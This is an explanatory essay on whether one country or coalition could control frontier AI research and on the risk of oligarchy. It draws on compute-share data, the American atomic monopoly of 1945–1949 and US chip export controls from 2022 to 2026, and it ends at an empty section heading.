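# Control of Frontier AI Research by One Country or Coalition, and the Risk of Oligarchy

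## What control of frontier AI research would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the research that produces them. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can write software, answer questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. Training and running these models takes more compute, the processing power of specialised chips, than all but a few companies can afford. Several of the companies building them aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

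A technology like that raises two linked questions. The first is whether one government, or a group of allied governments, could lead the research and control who else takes part. The second is whether a small group, public or private, could rule without answering to anyone else if it did gain control, and for how long.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of this work. The writer Dror Poleg, using a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the two countries account for almost all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The strongest models are American. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The previous record, 169, belonged to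 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google and Meta come next among the American developers, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, is also among the companies with the most compute.

China's leading laboratories include Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Their best model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Most Chinese developers publish their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

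The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. That matches Wang's figure of roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* uses sixteen to one. Nobody has an exact count, and it is unclear which chips should count as China's. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply comes from remote access to machines that Chinese companies do not own, and some estimates leave out smuggled chips.

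A few companies own most of the American share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, chiefly from those same companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. These shares could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a joint share of 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, their share would double in two and a half years.

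One company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others, and chip fabrication is the clearest example in the AI industry.

### Three strengths of control

"Control" can mean several things, and most confusion about who controls AI comes from conflating them. The weakest form is a lead, where a country's laboratories have the best models but everyone else is free to try to catch up. A stronger form is denial, where a government keeps others from getting what they need to catch up. A third form is direction, the power to decide what one's own laboratories build, whom they serve and when they stop.

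A country can have any of these without the rest. Taiwan has a means of denial because everyone depends on its chip factories, but it has no frontier laboratory. China trails in models, but Segal judges in *The AI Balance of Power* that its Communist Party is firmly in command of its relationship with the country's technology firms, even where their interests diverge. The United States leads in models and has powerful means of denial, but its control over its own companies is doubtful. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Anthropic's model in operations against Iran. The government probably would not have needed to punish Anthropic if it fully directed the country's laboratories.

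Figures for national shares of compute therefore need careful reading. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities that belong to firms headquartered in a country from activities that take place on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of them operates in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. According to the report, neither connection establishes government control. The American 72% likewise measures only where machines are located. How much of that compute the US government could commandeer, and what it would lose by doing so, are legal and political questions.

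Governments and companies have five main levers for exercising control:

- Chips: a state that licenses exports can keep the best processors from a rival, and under an American rule of November 2026 this extends to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.
- Model weights and research secrets: the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a laboratory that keeps them and its methods secret forces rivals to repeat the work instead of copying the result.
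- People: a country that attracts the best researchers, with high salaries and plenty of compute, strengthens its own laboratories and weakens the ones they leave.
- Capital: whoever finances the data centres influences which laboratories can attempt the next generation of models, and can attach conditions to the money.
- Law: through licences, contracts, bans or outright nationalisation, a state can compel a company to act or to refrain, and can bring the other four levers within its reach.

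Some of these levers are easier to control than others. Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are bulky and have to be manufactured, while weights are a file that can be copied. Parrack argues that the American lead is close to illusory if another state can steal the weights, copy the algorithms or train its own systems on the outputs of American ones. Control over researchers falls somewhere in between. American salaries still draw Chinese researchers, but 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work.

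### Measuring a lead, and what it is worth

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) names two measures of how far a follower is behind the leader. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

On a hypothetical test, the leader scores 50 in January and 62 in July, while the follower reaches 50 in July. The backward-looking gap is six months. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach 62, is twelve months if it gains one point a month, six if it gains two, as the leader did, and four if it gains three. The follower may still be behind when it reaches 62, since the leader will have improved in the meantime.

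The backward-looking figure is more commonly used because it rests on events that have already happened. The forward-looking figure is a forecast, and it also depends on the date from which the gap is counted. In one of scaling01's projections, Moonshot matches Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched in April 2026, in late December. That is almost nine months after the launch, which is how scaling01 counts, but only about five months after the date of the forecast. Both figures also vary with the skill tested, since a follower can match the leader at programming but be far behind in mathematics. Both usually rely on public release dates, which understate the lead of a developer that holds its models back. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

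Whether a lead of some months matters depends on what its holder could do with it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to permit "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a fairly short lead could be enough. In *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

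Six to nine months is less than that, but a lead of this length could still matter if AI research were automated, with AI systems doing the work of producing better AI systems. If that made technology advance ten times as fast, a four-month lead would allow as much progress as forty months do now. For this reason, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* links an early and rapid burst of automated research to a higher risk that one government or laboratory gains a decisive advantage.

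The arithmetic only works if copying does not speed up as well. If rivals could also learn, steal and imitate ten times as fast, the four-month lead would shrink to twelve days and the balance would be unchanged. A common view among people who expect gradual progress is that something like this would happen, with other projects always only slightly weaker than the leader and coalitions forming against whoever was ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo described and disputed this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version. The question remains open.

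A much stronger country may still fail to make others obey. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and argues that it failed in all three. Iraq serves as evidence for both sides of this debate, since superior weapons destroyed an army there in 1991 but did not produce the political order the United States wanted after 2003. Mateusz accepts that AI could give one side a smaller advantage, enough to bargain harder or to win a war with considerable losses. Controlling who may do frontier research would take less power than dominating the world, but more than having a model that scores higher on a test.

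### What oligarchy is

Oligarchy commonly means rule by the few. The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* recounts that Aristotle defined it instead as rule by people who hold power because of their wealth, however many they are. He thought oligarchs were few only because the rich are few everywhere.

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters (2011), in *Oligarchy*, defines oligarchs as people who command "massive concentrations of material resources" that they can use to defend or enlarge their wealth or their exclusive social position (quoted in La Vie des idées). Oligarchy, in his account, is the politics of defending that wealth. A general or a senior official may have great power without being an oligarch, because the power comes with the post. Winters told FORO (2025) that many members of elites are not oligarchs and many oligarchs are not members of elites, though some people use high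 position to become very rich and so become both.

Winters describes four types of oligarchy. In a warring oligarchy, rich men fight one another with their own forces, and in a ruling oligarchy they govern together. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one oligarch dominates and protects the property of the others. In a civil oligarchy, the rich have given up arms and rely on the law to protect their property. This last type is compatible with free elections. In Literary Hub's *Jeffrey A. Winters on the Rise of Oligarchic Democracy*, Winters was asked whether democracy is by definition the opposite of oligarchy, and he replied that it "absolutely is not".

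By that definition, the United States had oligarchs long before it had AI companies, and a few more billionaires would not change its system of government. The worry about AI concerns a group that the rest of society can no longer remove, tax or overrule, and whose power might rest on control of AI systems as well as on money. Oligarchy in this sense is rule by a small group that draws its power from concentrated wealth or capability and is not effectively answerable to everyone else.

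Market concentration is not the same as oligarchy. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, but they compete with one another, pay taxes and lose cases in court. Concentration can give owners the means to govern, but it becomes oligarchy only if they do govern. Autocracy differs from oligarchy in that an autocrat rules by commanding the state, including its offices and armed forces, and may keep the rich subordinate. If the Chinese state took the lead in AI and directed its laboratories as it does now, the result would more likely be a stronger autocracy than an oligarchy. In the United States either outcome is conceivable. Autocracy could result if officials end up commanding the companies, and oligarchy if the companies' owners end up commanding the officials.

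### What each outcome would require

To keep control of frontier research, one country or coalition would have to meet four conditions at once. Its chokepoints would have to be hard to get around through substitution or smuggling for as long as they mattered. Its lead would have to survive what ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls drafting, in which followers save effort by training on the leader's outputs, adopting methods it has already proved, or stealing its secrets. Its laboratories would have to obey even when doing so cost them money or offended their principles. Its allies would have to stay on its side, because some of the chokepoints are on their territory. If one condition failed, control would depend more heavily on the others. If TSMC's chips reached everyone, for instance, it would depend entirely on secrecy and speed.

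An AI oligarchy, by contrast, would require a small group that could rule without most other people's cooperation because machines did enough of the work. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, keep records, work and pay taxes, and those people could bargain by threatening to stop. No frontier developer is close to escaping that dependence in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI rent their chips from companies that are in some cases their competitors, depend on a factory in Taiwan, and need staff who can resign and customers who can leave. AI that could replace staff, officials and soldiers would remove some of those dependencies, but it would not by itself end the reliance on rented chips or the Taiwanese factory.

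## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could build an atomic bomb. It led the research, its government directed the laboratories, and it tried to deny everyone else the means to catch up. Writers on AI often return to these years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. However, the American monopoly is a single case, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) warns that one large shock could have changed the outcome. It therefore gives more weight to how people made their decisions than to the outcome itself.

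### Building the monopoly

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely costly to separate. Plutonium forms when natural uranium sits in a working reactor. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the United States needed about ten tonnes of natural uranium for each uranium-235 bomb, and about 500 tonnes for a plutonium programme that produced several bombs. Because both routes start with uranium ore, anyone who monopolised the ore could hope to decide who had the weapon.

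Britain was ahead at first in work on the atomic bomb. Its scientists concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, while a badly run committee was still overseeing the American effort. But Britain could not spare the resources in wartime, and it joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, as a junior partner. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms in a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their work, never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with others. The United States also gained a veto over Britain's commercial use of nuclear energy after the war.

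General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a secret team search tens of thousands of documents on uranium deposits in more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights to uranium and thorium, a metal that can also yield bomb material. Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how tens of millions of dollars passed through Groves's personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress. In 1945 Belgium granted exclusive rights to the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, which had the richest ore in the world, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering rare ores* (1986) is a full study of this diplomacy. By late 1945 Groves was reporting that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the world's uranium ore and 65%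 of its thorium. Ord gives a lower figure, about 90% of the high-grade uranium ore.

The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put atomic energy under a new civilian commission. To protect nuclear secrets, it also ended the sharing of nuclear technology with Britain, the United States' wartime partner. In January 1947 a British cabinet committee decided to build a bomb alone, partly because of the American withdrawal and partly because it feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would cease to be a great power. Britain became the third nuclear power when it tested its bomb in October 1952, and in 1958 the United States agreed to resume sharing nuclear technology.

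### The offer to give it up

While Congress debated secrecy, American diplomats proposed ending the monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading adviser, drew up a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that had a military use. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

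Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, made the plan tougher before he presented it in June. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, private companies would keep the mines, and Soviet resources would be surveyed before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe see this sequence as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have obtained the survey and then withdrawn, giving up little. The Soviet counterproposal, five days later, put disarmament first. It would have banned atomic weapons, required all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months, and kept the veto. Each side wanted the other to disarm or open up first. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union and Poland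 abstained, but the plan went no further.

It is unclear whether a fairer plan would have worked. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. The historian David Holloway is more pessimistic. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), his book *Stalin and the Bomb* argues that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs before using it. Stalin feared the American monopoly, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious way to end it. Zaidi and Dafoe also think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail.

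### Why the forecasts failed

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science administrators in the American programme, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. Their timing was almost right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and one month after the first American test.

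In the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948, Groves claimed that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, technical skill and number of scientists "to come even close to duplicating" the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. The test was later than Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, had originally promised; his target was 1947.

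Espionage is the best-known reason the Soviet Union built a bomb so quickly. Soviet agents sent home perhaps 10,000 typed pages. They obtained the British findings in autumn 1941, and in March 1943 they reported that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. Kurchatov and his chief designer copied that design because they were under pressure to work quickly, Holloway said in Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

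Ord reports common estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On these figures, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to between five and seven. The monopoly would still have ended, because the Soviet Union already had excellent physicists. In 1941, before the German invasion stopped their work, two of them had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235.

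The alliance with Britain was a weak point because it brought spies into the Manhattan Project along with expertise that the United States badly needed. For a couple of years, the British programme was Moscow's main source on the project, as a historian told the Nuclear Museum, and Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. The Americans also did not know how much information had leaked. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the project only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019).

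For a while, the ore blockade hindered the Soviet project more than the secrecy did. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would find enough uranium. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control. But a Soviet team found another hundred tons hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, in the Erzgebirge mountains along the Czech border. Most of the project's early uranium came from Eastern Europe, but the Soviet Union also had ore of its own. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the project back to a radium mine in Central Asia that prospectors had found in the nineteenth century.

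Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet atomic project, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Groves had counted only known deposits that were worth mining at the time. A government willing to mine regardless of cost could find more, and low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long.

Hiroshima also showed other governments that a bomb could work, which removed the risk of wasting money on something impossible. Ord compares the decision to start a bomb programme to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government that spent too little would get no bomb, and nobody knew how much was enough. The British report of 1941 estimated the cost of a uranium-235 plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

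Soviet files show that it took the bombing of Hiroshima to make Stalin pursue atomic weapons at full scale, although stolen British findings had been in Moscow for almost four years. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, had the findings in 1941 but suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. As late as May 1945, he and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

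### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly gave the United States little diplomatic influence. Holloway found that American officials talked of the bomb as a "master card" in bargaining over Eastern Europe but never worked out how to use it. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped to pressure Moscow with it, but by the end of 1945 he had seen that it was not helping and turned to negotiation over international control. Stalin responded to the monopoly by trying to look unafraid. He took a hard line on Eastern Europe and Berlin, and he blockaded Berlin in mid-1948, while the United States was still the only nuclear power.

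Stalin had reason to be confident. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Fuchs had told Moscow how few there were. Secrecy meant to keep the number from the Soviet Union also kept it from most of the American government, and American planners knew less about their own arsenal than Moscow did. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the number in 1947.

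This partly explains why the United States did not use the bomb to stop the Soviet programme. A handful of bombs could not have defeated a country of that size, and the American stockpile passed 100 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The army was demobilising and the public was tired of war. Officials who believed a Soviet bomb was many years away had little reason to consider such a drastic step, and they did not know how much uranium the Soviet Union was refining.

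The bomb may have kept Stalin from going further over Berlin. He was careful to stop short of war. But Holloway says that Stalin expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years and did not want one sooner, so he might have been just as careful without the bomb. The harm is easier to see. In Holloway's view, the hopes and fears surrounding the bomb helped break up the wartime alliance and start the Cold War.

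### From monopoly to club

The number of nuclear powers grew quickly at first. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, which brought the total to five in nineteen years. In the six decades since, only five more countries are known or believed to have built the bomb: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990, which leaves nine nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises the first five as nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise not to acquire the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament.

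Boudreaux and colleagues compare the NPT with the Baruch Plan and argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had been the excluded state with the strongest motive and the greatest ability to break the American monopoly, but by 1968 it was helping to prevent other states from getting the bomb. The NPT also asked less of countries without nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan would have required a rival with a bomb programme under way to open its territory to inspection, whereas most NPT members had no programme to give up, and many were protected by a nuclear ally. The NPT's inspections were also negotiable to a degree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that each country settled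 the details separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Few countries have made atomic bombs. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can monitor both, which explains the small number better than cost or secrecy does. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work, and these separate uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the wartime methods. The bomb became much cheaper to make, but still few countries made one. Secrecy is an even weaker explanation than cost, since the American government published an outline of the science and the industrial methods three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

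Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, further nuclear weapons add little strategic value. The superpowers kept building them anyway, but neither had to stay ahead to be safe from conquest. That made it easier for nuclear-armed rivals to coexist.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that nuclear weapons and AI are too different, because a bomb is a weapon and AI is useful in almost every kind of work. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive, since they can show in advance that a policy that worked for uranium will fail for AI.

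The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on civilian use. In the 1940s states paid for nearly all nuclear work, and its commercial value was uncertain. Groves could take control of the world's uranium without ruining an American export industry. Private companies lead AI and have customers all over the world, so denying the technology to a rival costs domestic businesses money. Safe uses of AI are also harder to separate from dangerous ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan placed great hope in "denaturing" reactor fuel by adding another isotope of uranium or plutonium so that the fuel could not be used in a bomb. That hope proved false. The problem is worse with a general-purpose AI model, because a model that can find software flaws for repair can also find them for an attack.

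The history of the bomb suggests that AI developers will struggle to keep their key ideas secret. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, these ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. The current American lead of six to nine months is within that range. Ord guesses that spying will remain highly effective, though he takes seriously the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could draw on a generation of foreign communists who were willing to help. AI companies also show their rivals that a better model can be built every time they release one, whereas the Manhattan Project kept the bomb's feasibility secret until Hiroshima.

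Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. That is still true of using or adapting a model, but not of training one at the frontier. The greater difficulty is that no level of AI capability is obviously enough for a country. Two nuclear powers could both be secure even if one had many more warheads. If a better AI model always brings a further advantage, the country in second place has no reason to accept its position, and the leader has no reason to let it catch up. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI as they did on the NPT until they share some idea of what stability would look like.

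*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, suggests that fear of sabotage could deter countries from seeking a monopoly on AI. If each side can wreck the other's AI projects, neither will dare to try, because an attempt would provoke hostile countermeasures. The 1940s support only part of this argument. Stalin did not accept the American atomic monopoly, but he responded by spying and building his own bomb, and he did not try to destroy the American plants. He might have taken greater risks if he had expected the monopoly to be permanent, but he had good reason to think that he could end it himself.

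The material needed for AI may be easier to control than the material needed for the bomb was. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials. Sastry and colleagues, in another of the works Hatz reviews, see advanced chips as the nearest equivalent in AI. In one respect, chips are easier to restrict than ore. The Soviet Union got around the ore blockade by mining in the mountains of Saxony, but a country cut off from chips would have to build factories to make its own.

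But Sastry and colleagues also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the release of a trained model. After Fuchs handed over the design of the bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years and several hundred thousand workers to produce one. A government that stole the weights of a frontier model could run it as soon as it had enough chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

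## American-led controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

Since October 2022, the United States has used export licences to keep China from buying the best AI chips or making its own. Chips are easier to restrict than uranium ore was, but the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Allied countries provide most of the machines, factories and memory, and the American companies that design the chips want to sell them to China.

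### From lithography machines to the data centre

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips on general sale. Factories use lithography machines to print these designs onto silicon in dozens of layers. Almost all of the most advanced machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Its best models use extreme ultraviolet light, and no other company sells comparable machines. A factory without an extreme ultraviolet machine can use an older one and expose some layers several times, but each added step costs money and spoils some of the chips.

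Japanese companies, mainly Tokyo Electron, make the equipment that coats the silicon before each exposure and develops it afterward, and American companies lead in several other tools. TSMC in Taiwan usually owns the factory. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that about 90% of the chips TSMC makes with one older generation of the technology work, compared with fewer than half at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. At that rate, SMIC has to make more than two chips for each one it can sell.

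Processors also need a fast supply of data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Other firms build the chips into servers for data centres. The data centres can be almost anywhere, because a customer in Beijing can use a machine in Malaysia over the internet.

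Each of the five countries could therefore slow or stop the supply. The United States also has unusually broad legal reach through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC has to follow American rules when a Chinese customer orders a chip.

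### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. BIS later said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Exporters needed a licence to sell China the best chips or the tools for making them.

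BIS chose which chips to restrict partly by a measure now known as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The newer H100 performs 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800. But the 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals.

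In October 2023, BIS dropped its test of connection speed and added a test of performance relative to chip area, which kept sellers from getting under the limit with smaller chips. National Law Review (2023) describes three rules issued together, covering chips, chipmaking equipment and blacklisted companies. BIS also restricted sales to the Middle East and to Chinese companies' overseas operations, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The chip calculated about a seventh as fast as the H100, but its memory was at least as fast, which suited it to running finished models.

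The United States needed Dutch and Japanese help to make its controls on chipmaking tools work, because China could otherwise have bought more from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, but Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect only in July, and the Dutch licence requirement for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines only in September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime, and China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023.

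In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and extended its authority to more goods made outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from the new controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools because they had similar controls of their own, but South Korea was not exempt.

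Chip factories turned out to be a weak point in the controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million processor dies, the silicon cores of chips, for front companies of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. That is ten times the number of Ascend 910B chips Huawei reportedly made in 2024. TSMC maintains that it followed the rules, and it stopped supplying the customer in question and reported it to the authorities. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced stricter checks on the customers of chip factories and packaging companies. Under these rules, BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

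### Reversals over diffusion, the H20 and the H200

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could have bought almost freely, while most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, would have faced limits. The rule also included the first American export controls on the weights of advanced AI models. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

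The promised replacement took eighteen months. Head Topics links that delay to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to import.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person and warned that the company stood to lose $5.5 billion. Three months after the halt, the administration let sales resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory, and said the government would take 25% of the revenue.

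From December 2025 through May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. The total does not show how many chips arrived, but it is more than four times Huawei's reported output of Ascend 910Bs in all of 2024.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS then reversed direction. On 16 November 2026 it released a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which took effect three days later. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang had resigned over a personal scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating for diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him a week later under pressure from Trump. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the rule's text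 to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency's own rule and may indicate a dispute inside the administration.

Under the rule, anyone who supplies restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. An operator also needs permission if it later starts using chips already in place to serve such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

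Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. About 40 countries already faced that requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the newly covered countries, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so export controls now depend even more on restricting chips.

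The rule is in force as of early December 2026, but many of the decisions that will determine its effect have not been made. Under guidance that BIS issued on 1 December, some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS will judge each request separately. The public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which suggests that operators may challenge them. Philip Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

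Chinese companies can still buy H200s if the department licenses the sale. The administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips for sale to China within six months. It now requires a licence before a foreign data centre can rent out more than about 750 chips. How strict the policy is in practice will depend on how many licences officials grant.

### The gap in numbers

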